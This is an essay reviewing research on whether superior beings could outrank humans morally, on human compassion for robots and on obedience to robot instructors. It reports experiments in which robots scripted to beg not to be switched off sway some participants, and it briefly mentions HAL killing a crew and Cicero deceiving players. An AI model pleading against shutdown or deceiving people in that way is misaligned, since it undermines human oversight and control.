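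Loyalty to one's species might justify the townspeople in resisting the alien, but it would give them only limited protection, because it would equally justify the alien in putting its own kind first. Choosing whom to rescue is also much simpler than the choice Williams described, which raises the further question of whether wiser beings would have a right to rule.

### Whether higher beings could sacrifice humans

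Robert Nozick described a different threat from superior beings in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Utilitarians say that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose the monster is an alien, and a town has ten loaves of bread. Each loaf would give a townsperson 1 unit of well-being and the alien 100. The total is 10 if the townspeople keep the bread and 1,000 if they give it all to the alien. A utilitarian would have to feed the alien even if the townspeople then starved, as long as starvation reduced their well-being by less than a further 990 units.

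Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. None of the rescue experiments tested it directly, because none described a being that could feel much more than a human can. The first chimpanzee study and the monkey experiments ruled out such a being by stating that everyone could suffer equally.

Nozick's second problem doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but might accept killing one animal for the same purpose. Nozick summed up this position as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he did not endorse it. If humans may treat animals this way because animals have lesser minds, then beings as far above humans as humans are above animals could claim the right to sacrifice humans. Nozick similarly argued that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals would have to accept being eaten by sufficiently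 superior visitors.

Williams had two answers. A meat-eater might be relying on how little an animal understands rather than on the distance between its mind and ours. A cow would then still be below the relevant level and a human above it, however clever the aliens were. He also thought that if the aliens really proposed to eat people, it would be crazy to debate their rights at all. The second answer is sensible practical advice, but it leaves open whether the aliens would be doing wrong.

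Most people don't accept utilitarianism for animals. *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, by Kahane and Caviola, draws on ten studies with 4,662 participants. In one scenario, a virus threatened 100 individuals, who could be saved only by sacrificing ten healthy ones to develop a vaccine. The victims and those they would save were humans or animals, depending on the case. Overall, people thought it somewhat wrong to sacrifice animals for others of the same species, but less wrong than sacrificing humans for humans. Kahane and Caviola conclude that people see a hierarchy in which every level has some protection against harm, but lower levels have less.

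If people extended this hierarchy upwards, superior aliens would owe humans more than Nozick's slogan implies. They would need a good reason to kill one human to save five others. But people also think humans may sacrifice animals for humans, and the same rule would let the aliens sacrifice humans for aliens. It isn't known whether people would accept that. Caviola and colleagues asked whether a human may harm an Atlan to help another human, but not whether an Atlan may harm a human to help another Atlan.

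### Three routes to superhuman standing

An alien could sacrifice humans on these grounds only if it had higher moral standing than they do. In *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways this might be possible.

An alien could have much more of whatever gives humans their moral standing. Depending on the theory, this might be the capacity for pleasure and pain, the ability to reason, or the ability to flourish through friendship, work and play. If a human matters more than a frog because she has more of it, an alien with far more than a human might matter more than she does.

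The alien could also have a capacity that humans lack and can't imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't consider whether an action is right, and it has no idea that it lacks this ability. Some further capacity might go beyond human moral reasoning in the way that moral reasoning goes beyond feeling pain. Someone who thinks that only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can reject this possibility, but anyone who thinks that several things matter has no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

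The last route depends on how we count people. Equality normally means that each person counts once, but Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. It isn't clear whether such a being should count as one person, a hundred, or something in between. For some purposes, it might deserve more weight than a single human.

The main objection to the first route is that people don't think a moody person who feels everything intensely deserves more consideration than a calm one, or that a brilliant philosopher deserves more than her slower neighbour. Moral status may instead depend on reaching a threshold, above which everyone has full and equal status. A superior alien and the townspeople would all be above it, so they would be equals. Schwitzgebel replies that a being might have so much more of a capacity that it would differ from humans in kind. It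 might also have equal status but more at stake, as when utilitarians favour humans over mice because humans have richer experiences.

*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on the pro-animal-research website Speaking of Research, considers whether a superior species, the Gorgons, could experiment on humans as humans do on animals. It argues that a moral civilization would refuse, because all moral agents are equal. People who accept this argument can support experiments on mice without accepting experiments on themselves. But the argument doesn't protect humans who are not moral agents, such as babies, unless they qualify on other grounds. The Gorgons might also set the threshold for equality above moral agency, at a level that they reach and humans don't.

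The experiments give mixed evidence about whether people believe in a threshold. When Caviola and colleagues asked about two impaired humans with different mental capacities, 67.2% thought it equally right to save either, which fits a threshold. But in both countries, adults and children were considerably more inclined to save a monkey when it was cleverer than any person than when it was only as clever as the person. This suggests they thought capacities above human level mattered, though they may have been thinking of the cleverer monkey's rarity or usefulness.

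The second route would be harder to test, since no vignette can describe a capacity that its readers can't imagine. For the third, the only evidence is that people care about numbers. Spanish adults in *Becoming Speciesist* clearly favoured a very clever person over one equally clever monkey, but leaned slightly towards the monkeys when there were five of them (0.16). That doesn't show how they would count one monkey that could become five.

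Some critics of human enhancement fear that it could create people with greater moral status, who might then be allowed to harm the unenhanced in ways that are now wrong. Allen Buchanan questioned whether enhancement could create such people and whether their status would permit such harm. Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response fails. He proposes instead that even if unenhanced humans lost some of their immunity to harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse.

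### More to gain, or higher standing

An alien could therefore have a stronger claim than a human for two different reasons, which Shulman and Bostrom (2020) name in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A super-beneficiary, like the alien with the bread, gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. If the alien and the neighbour had equally painful headaches and there was only one painkiller, the alien would have a special claim to it only if it were a super-patient.

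The threshold reply rules out super-patients but not super-beneficiaries, because two beings can have equal standing even if one has much more to gain. Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with conscious software, which might need little energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, using it for the digital minds would support 120 times as much life. They argue that this would affect people who aren't utilitarians too. For example, a government that paid everyone an equal basic income could run out of money if the number of digital citizens grew quickly enough.

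*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this conflates two things. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual that outweighs a human, but a large population can outweigh humans even if each member counts for no more than one human. In the boat example, if the rescuer could save either her neighbour or a hundred aliens, she could choose the aliens without thinking that any one of them mattered more than her neighbour.

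Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans and super-beneficiaries could compromise, because they want such different amounts. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian would think the result almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might also do very well, since Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer. The compromise depends on having plenty to share, so it can't settle who should get the last place in a boat.

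## When people feel compassion for machines, and why power weakens it

People feel sorry for some machines without knowing whether the machines can feel pain, much as the child felt sorry for the limping alien. They sympathize with small robots that whimper or plead, though less than they would with a person, and some people act on that sympathy. How people react to powerful machines is less clear. They seem to lose sympathy for beings that want to hurt them, but there is little direct evidence that strength or intelligence alone reduces sympathy.

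### Empathy, sympathy and helping

Suppose a robot dog falls down some stairs and yelps. One onlooker takes the yelp to mean pain, another winces, another feels sorry for the robot, and another goes to pick it up. Researchers often call each of these reactions empathy, but any of them can occur without the others.

*Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022) distinguishes between empathy, sympathy and helping. Cognitive empathy is working out what another being feels, and affective empathy is feeling something similar. Sympathy is feeling bad for the other being and wanting things to go better for it, and compassion is a strong form of sympathy. A bully may have plenty of cognitive empathy, because he has to know what will hurt. Helping is a behaviour, and people may help out of sympathy, politeness or fear of getting into trouble.

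On this account, people feel sympathy only if they think that the trouble is serious, that the sufferer is not to blame for it, and that the sufferer matters in some way. A powerful being could fail any of these tests. The townspeople might think that the alien can easily survive a broken leg, or that it deserved one for attacking the town.

Loose terms have confused some of the research. In 2009, Laurel Riek and colleagues measured what they called empathy for robots by asking viewers how sorry they felt for the main character in a film clip. People who scored higher on a standard empathy questionnaire did not feel sorrier, perhaps because it mostly measures skill at reading other people. Cameron and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, define empathy as both sharing experiences and feeling compassion. Their example is the public reaction to the destruction of hitchBOT,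 a hitchhiking robot. Many people were upset, but they may have felt sorry for the robot, sorry for its makers, or angry with whoever destroyed it.

### Watching a robot get hurt

Several of the best-known experiments used Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2012) showed people one video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that 40 volunteers watched the clips, in which Pleo purred and babbled when shown affection, and cried and choked when abused.

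The viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones and concern for the robot, Pleo. Some had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but they reacted no differently from those who had never seen it.

Arousal alone doesn't show compassion, since choking noises might upset people whatever made them. Viewers of a torture video may also guess which feelings the researchers expect them to report. To address this, *Faces of Emotion* analysed the facial movements of 62 people as they watched Pleo. Those who saw the torture made different expressions from those who saw friendly treatment, and their reported feelings differed in the same way as in the earlier study.

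People's compassion for a robot also depends on how it looks and behaves. In *Facing Social Robots*, viewers who saw robots being mistreated felt most pity for Pleo, a toy dinosaur, less for Reeti, a humanlike robot, and least for a Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. Robots that expressed emotion drew stronger reactions than those that didn't.

Researchers have looked for the same reaction in the brain. For *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues scanned 14 people while they watched videos of a human, the robot Pleo and a green box being treated affectionately or violently. The human wore green to match Pleo. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*, affection towards the human and the robot produced similar activity in limbic areas of the brain, which are involved in emotion.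 When someone shook them, dropped them or put a plastic bag over their heads, there was much more activity in response to the human than to the robot. Participants also said they felt more empathy for the human.

Fourteen people is a very small sample, and limbic activity accompanies many emotions besides compassion. The experiment also had no stuffed animal for comparison, so the reaction may not have been specific to robots.

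Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, used scalp electrodes to time the brain responses of 15 students to photographs of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the painful pictures produced a larger response than the harmless ones for both kinds of hand. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the effect was clear only for human hands, but the difference between human and robot hands was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079), so the result does not establish that empathy for robots is slower to start. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human one, so the students may have been reacting partly to its shape.

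In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) first asked 63 people what human and robot faces seemed to be feeling. When a needle pierced the face, the most common answer was "pain" for both humans and robots. Another 39 people then rated how much pain each face felt, while sensors measured activity at the front of the raters' brains.

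Participants rated the human faces as being in more pain than the robot faces, even when no needle had touched them, and the needle raised both ratings by about the same amount. The sensors detected no difference between brain responses to human and robot pain. But they also detected none between responses to painful and neutral pictures, even of humans, so the study can't show that the brain responds to the two kinds of pain alike.

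Living with a robot does not seem to change these reactions much. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019) scanned the brains of 26 people before and after they spent a week with a social robot at home. The researchers expected participants to respond more strongly to a robot's pain afterwards, but they didn't.

The wider literature is uneven. *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy* (2024), a systematic review, started with 484 articles and found only 11 that studied healthy adults and measured empathy with a psychological test or questionnaire. Their samples ranged from 10 to 578 people. Six of the studies used questionnaires that the researchers had designed themselves, and some were about robots that displayed empathy rather than people who felt it. In one of the more relevant studies, 220 people encountered a robot that told a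 sad, funny or neutral story while failing at a task. The sad story made them feel more empathy and more willing to help. In another, 265 people responded less emotionally to robots than to a human.

The finding that people feel something when a robot appears to suffer is fairly secure because it recurs across different robots and methods. The size of the effect is hard to state because the studies measured different things. The brain research adds little to what people report about themselves.

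### Robots that ask to stay on

Feeling sorry for a robot in a video requires no sacrifice, so experiments that give people something to do are more informative. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University, had some participants shake a robot. She told heise online, in *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*, that people felt guiltier about treating a robot badly if it seemed to suffer. According to the university's account of her research, participants could also shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most were willing to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when it made pitiful sounds. This is stronger evidence of compassion than a questionnaire answer because they gave up the chance to shorten the task, although they may also have wanted to avoid an unpleasant noise.

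Other researchers have had robots ask people not to switch them off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind alongside the iCat, a robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. It gave either clever or poor suggestions, and was either polite or pushy. The researchers had told participants that turning it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When participants were told to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

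All 38 participants included in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the clever, polite robot and 11.8 seconds with the unhelpful, pushy one. Bartneck and colleagues interpreted the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. But people might also hesitate because they are enjoying the robot's company or want to hear what it will say next. The groups were also small, with only 8 or 11 members each.

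In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao protested to 43 of them, saying it was scared it would not "brighten up again". Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection.

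Eight of the 14 people who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will (they could give more than one reason). Pitying something is different from respecting its will. Someone can pity a frightened animal and still take it to the vet, but respecting its will would mean leaving it at home. Other participants thought they had a free choice, were curious about what would happen next, or were afraid of doing something wrong.

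Friendliness mattered less than the researchers had expected. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and was businesslike with others, but the difference had no significant effect on whether they left it on. Among those who switched off Nao despite its protests, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer (14.4 seconds against 6.2). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden show of fear from such an unemotional machine confused them. If so, hesitation is a poor measure of compassion, which also weakens the conclusion from the iCat experiment.

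In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), researchers told 106 Hungarian students to turn off a Nao robot when they had finished a task. As the students reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The researchers counted 35 of them (33%) as complying with its request.

That figure overstates how many defied the experimenter, because it includes students who said they didn't know what to do. All of them turned Nao off once the experimenter assured them it was safe. Students who felt more tense about the request were more likely to hold back, which could mean they were distressed for the robot or just unsure of the rules. The study also had no silent robot for comparison. Some of the 35 might have complied because they thought the robot's request was part of the procedure, so the result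 is partly evidence about obedience.

Only a minority of people in these experiments gave up anything for the robot, and they gave up very little. In a 2005 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, the experimenter urged participants to give a robot electric shocks as punishment for its mistakes. All of them continued to the strongest shock, although they showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable.

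### Kindness without belief

The students who spared Nao presumably knew that it was a machine with a script. People show some concern even for machines that they don't think can feel. The survey by Ladak and colleagues measured moral standing by asking how wrong it would be to harm an entity and how much moral concern it deserved. Participants thought ChatGPT could feel about as little as a rock, but they gave it more moral standing than a rock. The robot puppy Jennie scored 16.9 out of 100 for the capacity to feel and 35.9 for moral standing. But participants gave every machine on the list less moral standing than an ant.

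Some of this concern may be for people rather than machines. Smashing a lonely woman's robot puppy would wrong her even if the puppy felt nothing. Participants gave a Tesla self-driving car more moral standing than ChatGPT, perhaps because a car is expensive and belongs to somebody.

This explanation doesn't fit Nao as well, because nobody loses anything when a robot is switched off for the night. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass suggested in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. For most of human history, anything that talked and responded was a person, so a few social cues are enough to trigger the habits that people use with one another. An onlooker could react to a robot's frightened voice without believing that the robot was frightened.

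The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of automatic response an "alief", to distinguish it from a belief. One of her examples is a visitor who trembles on a glass walkway high above a canyon, even though she is sure it will hold. If an onlooker's pity for Pleo is like this, it could be sincere and strong without showing that he thinks the robot has feelings. A questionnaire records his considered opinion, which may differ from his first reaction.

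Other people may be acting on a considered opinion. Someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a robot suffers might still leave it on, since doing so is no trouble to her. She might also care what kind of person she is. One man in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues said that a good human would not want to make anything experience fear. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to them will become harder in his dealings with humans. On that view, a person could have reason to be kind to a robot even if it had no moral standing.

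*Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* goes further, arguing that anyone who empathizes with a robot already treats it as having experiences, and therefore as having at least minimal moral standing. This may describe the person's attitude correctly, but it doesn't show that the robot has moral standing. People also see sadness in a cartoon robot without concluding that anyone owes it anything. Whether people would support policies to protect machines is a separate question, and in one survey most gave only weak support to protecting AI from cruelty.

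### Grief for withdrawn chatbots

People pity the robot dinosaur Pleo because it has a body and whimpers. Chatbots do neither of these things, but many users become attached to them after months of conversation. Companies can change or withdraw a chatbot overnight, so some of these users have had to deal with losing one.

In February 2023, the company behind the AI companion app Replika stopped the app's companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companion was no longer the same person. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) and found that users who thought the companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed later in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks asked its users about it for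 *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Some were indifferent, but others grieved as they might for a person.

General-purpose chatbots have provoked similar reactions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, with GPT-5. So many users protested about losing GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users described it as a friend or partner. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protesters were therefore a small and unusual group, though 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still hundreds of thousands of people.

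A user can grieve for GPT-4o because she misses its warmth, but she feels compassion for the model only if she thinks that withdrawal was bad for it. Public protests mix grief and compassion, and surveys of bereaved users seldom separate them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguished the two in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its publicly released models. It gave users' attachment as one reason and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests as another.

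These cases suggest that people can have strong feelings toward a capable machine. GPT-4o was far more capable than Pleo, but its users experienced it as a patient companion that never threatened them.

### Doers and victims

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner offered one reason people might feel less sorry for a powerful agent. In *Moral Typecasting* (2009), they argued that people see moral events as having two roles, someone who does good or harm and someone who receives it. Once people have cast someone in one role, they find it hard to imagine him in the other. A hero or a villain therefore seems less able to suffer, and a victim seems less responsible.

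Seven studies supported this. Participants thought that people who had done good or evil were less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them, and that people who had received good or evil were less capable of doing either. Most surprisingly, participants were more willing to inflict pain on someone who did good than on someone who did nothing, as if doing good made a person better able to bear it.

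If this applies to machines, people would see an AI that runs a power grid or decides who gets a loan as a doer, and would find it hard to see it as something that others could hurt. The theory may also help explain why respondents in the mind-perception survey thought God could plan and act but feel very little.

Typecasting can also work in the other direction. In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Wegner found that people attributed more of a mind to a robot, a patient in a vegetative state and a corpse after reading that someone had deliberately harmed them. By this account, seeing someone torture Pleo helped make it look to viewers like something with feelings. They didn't first decide that it could feel and then pity it.

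The philosopher Adam Arico argued in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) that Gray and Wegner's main findings don't require their theory. For example, participants might think that a saint like Mother Teresa would volunteer to suffer in someone else's place, so giving her the pain would respect her wishes. They could believe this without thinking she would feel it less.

The theory is also about what an agent does rather than how powerful it is. A giant alien asleep in a field isn't helping or harming anyone, and if townspeople tied it up and beat it, it would be the victim. Typecasting therefore predicts less pity for a powerful agent mainly when people think of it as using its power.

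### Harmfulness and threat

People may also withhold concern from beings they think are hostile. Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin tested this with animals in *Cruel Nature* (2014). In four studies, participants gave harmful animals less moral standing than harmless ones. The effect was separate from how intelligent participants thought the animals were and how much they thought the animals could suffer.

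One of the studies separated an animal's disposition to do harm from its ability to do so, and found that only the disposition lowered its moral standing. Another suggested that participants were mainly concerned about harm to humans. These results suggest that an alien would lose people's sympathy by being vicious, even if it were weak, but not by being strong if it were gentle.

This makes the link between power and pity less direct. A chatbot's intelligence would not reduce people's pity for it, but any sign that it wished them harm would. But people often have to guess what a powerful stranger wants. Myers and Everett's participants thought a superintelligent machine would be more moral than a weaker one, yet in several studies they also thought it more dangerous.

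People can feel threatened by an autonomous machine even if it has done nothing wrong. In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed people a video of robots. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could not. The first group saw the robots as a greater threat to human jobs, safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research.

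The researchers measured threat and opposition, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would have felt if one of the robots had been hurt. Its results also seem to conflict with the study of Nao, in which a robot that expressed a will of its own got better treatment. But Nao could only plead and couldn't stop anyone from pressing the button, whereas a robot that can ignore commands might. A machine's autonomy may therefore make people sympathize with it when they hold the power, but fear it when the machine does.

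*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) offers some evidence about robots that use force. Participants watched 16 video clips of people abusing either a human or a robot in identical ways. Their judgments of the abuse did not differ significantly between human and robot victims. When the victim fought back, however, they judged the robot more harshly than the human, mainly because its response seemed more abusive. They had condemned the attacks on the robot but did not grant it the same right to defend itself. The study asked about morality rather than pity, so people could have condemned the robot's violence and still felt sorry for it.

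### Whether people simply doubt that machines feel

A simpler explanation is that people feel little compassion for machines in general, powerful or not, because they think most machines have no feelings. If so, they would pity a supercomputer as little as a pocket calculator. To test this, researchers would need to vary a machine's power while keeping its apparent capacity to feel the same.

The ratings collected by Ladak and colleagues give this explanation some support. Among the 14 AI systems, average scores for the capacity to feel ranged only from 4.9 for the Roomba to 16.9 for the robot puppy. The Roomba has almost no power over anyone, yet participants gave it the least moral standing. How much participants thought a machine could feel predicted its moral standing more than twice as strongly as how much they thought it could plan and act.

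Power may weaken concern for two of the systems, but their different scores for feeling could also explain the difference in their moral standing. Cicero, a program that can negotiate and deceive in the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest score for planning and self-control (39.4) but relatively low moral standing. The robot puppy had the lowest score for planning and self-control (21.9) and the highest moral standing, but it also had the highest score for feeling.

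The full set of ratings is a better test, and it goes against the idea that capability reduces concern. When Ladak and colleagues controlled for how much people thought the machines could feel, machines that seemed better at planning and self-control received slightly more moral concern. The link was stronger for AI systems than for the other entities. Participants held the Tesla more morally responsible for harm than any other AI, but also gave it more moral standing than most. If people could see an agent only as a doer or a victim, the most responsible machine should have had some of the lowest moral standing.

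These are correlations, and the owner's interests may have raised the car's score. A few experiments changed a machine's apparent abilities or its rank, and they also don't show that power reduces pity. Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and feeling after seeing its answers to three short prompts. In the iCat experiment, participants took longer to switch off a robot that gave good advice. In the study by Őrsi and colleagues, some students supervised the robot and others worked with it as an equal. Among supervisors, 28% left it on, compared with 34% of equals, a difference that could be due to chance. However, supervisors were quicker to refuse its request and slower to grant it.

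None of these machines had real power over the participants. Őrsi and colleagues deliberately left out a condition in which the robot outranked the student. Pleo, Nao and the iCat are small enough to pick up, and ChatGPT's three answers posed no threat. The experiments show that people can feel compassion for a capable machine, but they didn't test how people feel about a dangerous one.

The two explanations may also be hard to separate, because typecasting is partly a theory of why people doubt that an agent feels. If seeing a robot as a victim makes it seem more able to suffer, seeing it as a master might make it seem less so. An experiment could compare the explanations by describing the same injured robot as controlling a toy train, a city's water supply or an army, and as either friendly or hostile. If people thought it felt equal pain in every version but pitied the hostile one less,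 harmfulness would be the better explanation. If they thought the robot with the army felt less pain even when friendly, that would support typecasting.

The title of the iCat study comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an astronaut disconnects it. HAL has killed most of the crew, but many viewers feel sorry for it when its voice slows down and it can no longer hurt anyone.

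## Whether people obey machines

Participants could switch off the robots that pleaded to stay on. In other experiments, researchers put similar robots in charge and measured how long people obeyed them. Many participants continued tasks they wanted to stop, but it is less clear that they thought the robot had any right to command them.

Suppose the alien tells the town to leave by nightfall and everyone goes. A shopkeeper leaves out of obedience, because the alien told him to. His neighbour leaves out of conformity, because she sees the whole street leaving. An engineer leaves in reliance on the alien, because she thinks its instruments are better than hers at detecting a failing dam.

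An experiment that only counts who leaves would record all three as compliance. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, define compliance as a positive response to a system's request or recommendation, such as giving a thumbprint to an airport scanner. A traveller may do this just to catch her flight, but researchers often treat such behaviour as a sign of trust.

### Milgram's procedure

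In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this. If they hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat urged them on with four increasingly firm prompts. In one version, 26 of 40 people gave the maximum shock, according to the British Psychological Society.

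Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed in Milgram's experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends Milgram's own view that people come to see themselves as instruments of the authority and feel less responsible for their actions. Others argue that participants believed in the research and wanted it to succeed. A third group thinks that people dread confronting the experimenter. The paper cites an analysis that supports this last explanation. In versions where people could stop without a direct clash, an average of 11% gave all the shocks, compared with 55% where they had to defy the experimenter openly.

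These explanations lead to different predictions about robots. If people obey because they can't bear to be rude to someone's face, they should find a robot easier to refuse. If they obey because they value the research, it should matter less whether a person or a robot reads out the prompts.

### Boring and embarrassing orders

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) replaced Milgram's electric shocks with a tedious task. Participants renamed computer files by hand, changing ".jpg" to ".png", for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to quit heard prompts modelled on Milgram's, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." For each participant, the experimenter was either a 27-year-old man in a lab coat or a Nao robot, 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

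The man kept 86% of his participants working for the full 80 minutes, and the robot kept 46%. With only 13 or 14 people in each group, both percentages are imprecise. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers write that people argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and that some who suspected it was broken carried on anyway. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that participants also complained more crudely to the robot than to the man, sometimes swearing at it. This suggests that they found it easier to be rude to the robot, as the confrontation theory predicts.

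Later experiments also found that people obeyed robots, usually less than they obeyed humans. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found that about half of participants kept renaming files for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Changing the robot's body made no detectable difference, even when the body was just a computer server that could talk and flash lights. When Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) compared supervisors of a tedious task, 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. Those under the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively, so counting only who stayed to the end would overstate how well the robot supervised.

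*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gave participants a task that seemed more useful. They practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, coached by a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba. The first four times they asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising. In the first study, of 60 civilians, those with the human coach practised for an average of 21.5 minutes after first asking to stop, compared with just under 10 for those with either robot. In the second, 91 US Air Force cadets also complied less with robots, even though one robot was about six feet tall and the cadets were used to following orders.

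Some of these participants may have relied on the coach's judgment, since a coach might know when a trainee needs more practice. But the computer kept showing them scores just above the pass mark, which gave them a reason to think they were ready.

In two experiments with embarrassing orders, people obeyed machines about as much as they obeyed humans. Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, asked 60 women to do up to 18 tasks, including imitating a monkey and saying something really insulting to the instructor. The women obeyed about equally whether the instructor, who appeared by video chat, was a woman or an animated character. The paper also describes an experiment by Isabelle Menne in which 77% of participants carried out every embarrassing task for a human and 76% did so for a Nao robot.

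One possible reason for the difference is that a human instructor is also an audience. People may feel more pressure to obey a person but also more shame at galloping like a horse in front of one, and the two effects could cancel out. The human instructor in the video-chat study was not in the room, which would also have made her easier to refuse.

### Shocks on a robot's orders

In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used Milgram's original task. They told 20 people to obey a robot and 20 to obey a professor while giving shocks to an actor in the next room. For ethical reasons, the experiment ended at the tenth button, marked 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland reports that the two who refused the professor did so at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both did so at button 8.

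Since 18 of the 20 participants in the robot group obeyed, a rough 95% confidence interval for the obedience rate is 70% to 97%. The study is good evidence that most people like these participants would follow a robot's orders up to 150 volts in this setting. It is weak evidence that the robot had as much authority as the professor, because the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 21 percentage points in the professor's favour to 21 in the robot's. With 18 people obeying the professor, a standard significance test would have detected a difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot.

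The procedure also can't easily show which of two authorities is stronger, because nearly everyone obeys. In the 2025 experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten buttons for a human experimenter, again 90%. More people might have refused the robot at higher voltages, where Milgram's volunteers believed they were causing severe pain.

90% of people would shock a stranger for a robot, but only 46% would rename files for one. Giving the shocks meant pressing ten buttons, which takes much less time than 80 minutes of renaming files, and each shock was only slightly stronger than the last. The percentages depend so much on the task that neither is a general measure of how obedient people are to robots.

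### A faulty guide

In the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Forty-two volunteers followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. With some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

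In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller tests of different failures. Participants began to question the robot's directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggested that the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. If so, its authority was probably epistemic. People follow an illuminated exit sign without thinking it has a right to command them, and these volunteers might have assumed that the building's managers had programmed the robot with the best route. Seeing it get lost on the way to a conference room should have made them trust it less, but didn't prove that it had the wrong fire exits in its memory.

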